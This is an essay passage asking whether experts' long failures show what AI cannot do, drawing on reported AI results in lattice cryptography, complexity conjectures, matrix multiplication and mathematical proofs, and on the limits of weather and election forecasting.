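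The most alarming result came in November, when Anthropic published a new attack on certain problems about structured lattices. Two US standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on such lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. It would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. But the attack does mean that scaling the standards up would increase their security against quantum attacks much more slowly than people had believed.

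Anthropic reported no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure. This failure is more reassuring than the earlier failures of human experts, because it comes from a model that had just found what those experts missed. If that model can't break the standards with a given amount of effort, less able attackers presumably can't either. But the panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and we can't infer from this model's failure what a stronger one will do.

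### Conjectures that rested on failure

Computer scientists can seldom prove that a problem is hard, so they have long had to decide how much to infer from people's failures. Bill Gasarch drafted his reasons for believing several problems were hard two years before AI was applied to them. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes the draft.

The first of these problems, 3SUM, is to find out whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and most experts believed no method could do substantially better. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. For each, Gasarch's first reason was that lots of people had tried to do better and failed. He called this "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting".

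The third belief was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, in which we have n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each mention three of them. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. The hypothesis says that we can't do fundamentally better:

there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps

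Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems were hard. It was refuted in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI found a method that takes roughly 2^(n × s) steps, where s is proportional to log log n / √(log n). As n grows, s approaches zero, so for large enough n it is smaller than any positive constant c we could put in the hypothesis. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later.

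The same month, Anthropic's AI disproved the other two beliefs by finding a method for 3SUM that takes n^1.9992 steps and one for APSP that takes n^2.9995. Gasarch took some comfort in the fact that AI had proved a fourth assumption about hardness, the Unique Games Conjecture. So three of the four beliefs that experts held without proof were false.

Yet very little has changed for anyone who needs to solve these problems. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring constant factors. Halving the steps would require a list of 2^1250 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The 3-SAT method is even less practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer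 could store.

The experts' long failure was therefore poor evidence that no faster method exists, but fairly good evidence that no useful one was about to appear. Sceptics about AI usually need only the second conclusion. They don't have to show that a machine could never take over a country, only that it couldn't do so with realistic resources. But in other fields the gain may be large. The attack on the smallest version of HAWK, for example, went from impractical to running in hours.

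As Fortnow points out, the results that relied on the refuted hypothesis may still be true. But researchers now need another reason to believe them. Similarly, when AI does something it supposedly couldn't, a reassuring conclusion that relied on that limit may still be true, but it needs other support.

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that this was under 10% of the problems the model had been given. Someone who predicted that the model would fail on each problem because mathematicians had failed would have been right more than 90% of the time, though that share will differ for the next model.

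In 2022 Fortnow wrote that we were a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs. Within five years AI was finding proofs itself. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. He makes one exception for P versus NP, the question of whether we can quickly solve every problem whose answers we can quickly check. He thinks settling it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

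The age of an open problem is another poor guide, because it doesn't show how much work people have done on it. The Riemann hypothesis, about the pattern of the prime numbers, went unproved for nearly 170 years. But in August 2026 Scientific American explained that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it because they thought it a waste of time. That summer, a member of Anthropic's staff who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model's first 650 ideas all failed. When told to try again, it ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new partial result. A proof found with AI followed in November.

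### Are people already near the limit?

A stronger version of the sceptics' argument gives a reason why extra ability wouldn't help. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in some tasks much of the error is unavoidable and trained people are already close to the best possible performance. They name two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests, and predict that AI won't do meaningfully better at either than trained people, especially people in teams.

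Experts' failure implies that AI will fail too if doing better is beyond any possible ability. For example, no one, including a superintelligence, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. To use this argument, we need a way to tell whether people have reached such a limit, because we can only see that they have stopped improving.

Cegłowski himself gives an example of how this can mislead. Someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age, he says, might think nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. He gives this example while laying out the case for superintelligence, and he agrees that we have no reason to think human intelligence is near a natural limit.

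Matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly, has a longer record. Multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with n rows each takes about n^ω steps, where ω depends on the method. The figures come from Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) and a later post.

| Year | Best known ω | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | The method taught in schools |
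| 1969 | 2.807 | People |
| 1990 | 2.376 | People |
| 2012 | 2.37286 | People |
| 2024 | 2.37134 | People |
| August 2026 | 2.37118 | Google DeepMind's AI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's AI |

Between 1990 and 2024, some of the best people in the field lowered the upper bound on ω by only about 0.005. AI then lowered it by another 0.12 in two months. From the human record alone, one might well have put the limit at about 2.37.

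In November OpenAI's AI proved that no method that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides the entries can beat an exponent of 2.25. Such a method needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Gasarch had expected either a further improvement or a long pause that would make him suspect 2.25 was the limit, and it hadn't occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

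The proof applies to a superintelligence as much as to us, like the proof that nobody can read a one-time pad without the key. As usual, though, it doesn't cover every possible method. Computers ultimately work on individual bits, and a method that uses this might do better. Gasarch thinks the same limit probably holds there too, but that is again a judgement without a proof.

Weather forecasting has a limit that nobody can prove so neatly but that researchers can estimate without looking at how well forecasters do. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that tiny differences in the starting conditions can grow until two forecasts have nothing in common. In a simple version, the error doubles every d days:

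error after t days = starting error × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 32 times its starting size. The forecast is then useful for ten days. Halving the starting error adds only two more days, and making the forecast useful for 20 days would require a starting error 32 times smaller. In the real atmosphere, small errors grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in the measurements adds even less time. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. A superhuman AI could measure the air more precisely or calculate better, but it would face the same growth of errors.

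Forecasts still had plenty of room to improve well within that limit. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a Google DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. An extra day's warning can matter a great deal to a city that has to evacuate. Anyone who had taken the forecasters' record as the limit would have ruled out this gain, even though it is consistent with Lorenz's findings about chaos.

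The limits that Narayanan and Kapoor propose have less support than this. AI has already beaten elite debaters at changing people's views on policy, so humans had not reached the limit of that kind of persuasion, even if much of AI's advantage came from typing faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about whether AI can get people to act against their own interests, which those experiments didn't test. Their prediction remains open, and the weak record of human persuaders gives it some support.

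For elections, we have no equations that tell us how fast forecasting errors grow. Suppose the best forecasters call 80% of close races correctly. The other 20% might depend on chance events, such as a scandal or a storm on polling day, or on available facts that nobody put together. The forecasters' record would look the same either way. An AI that could read every local newspaper in the country would do better only in the second case, so we can find out by testing its forecasts against theirs.
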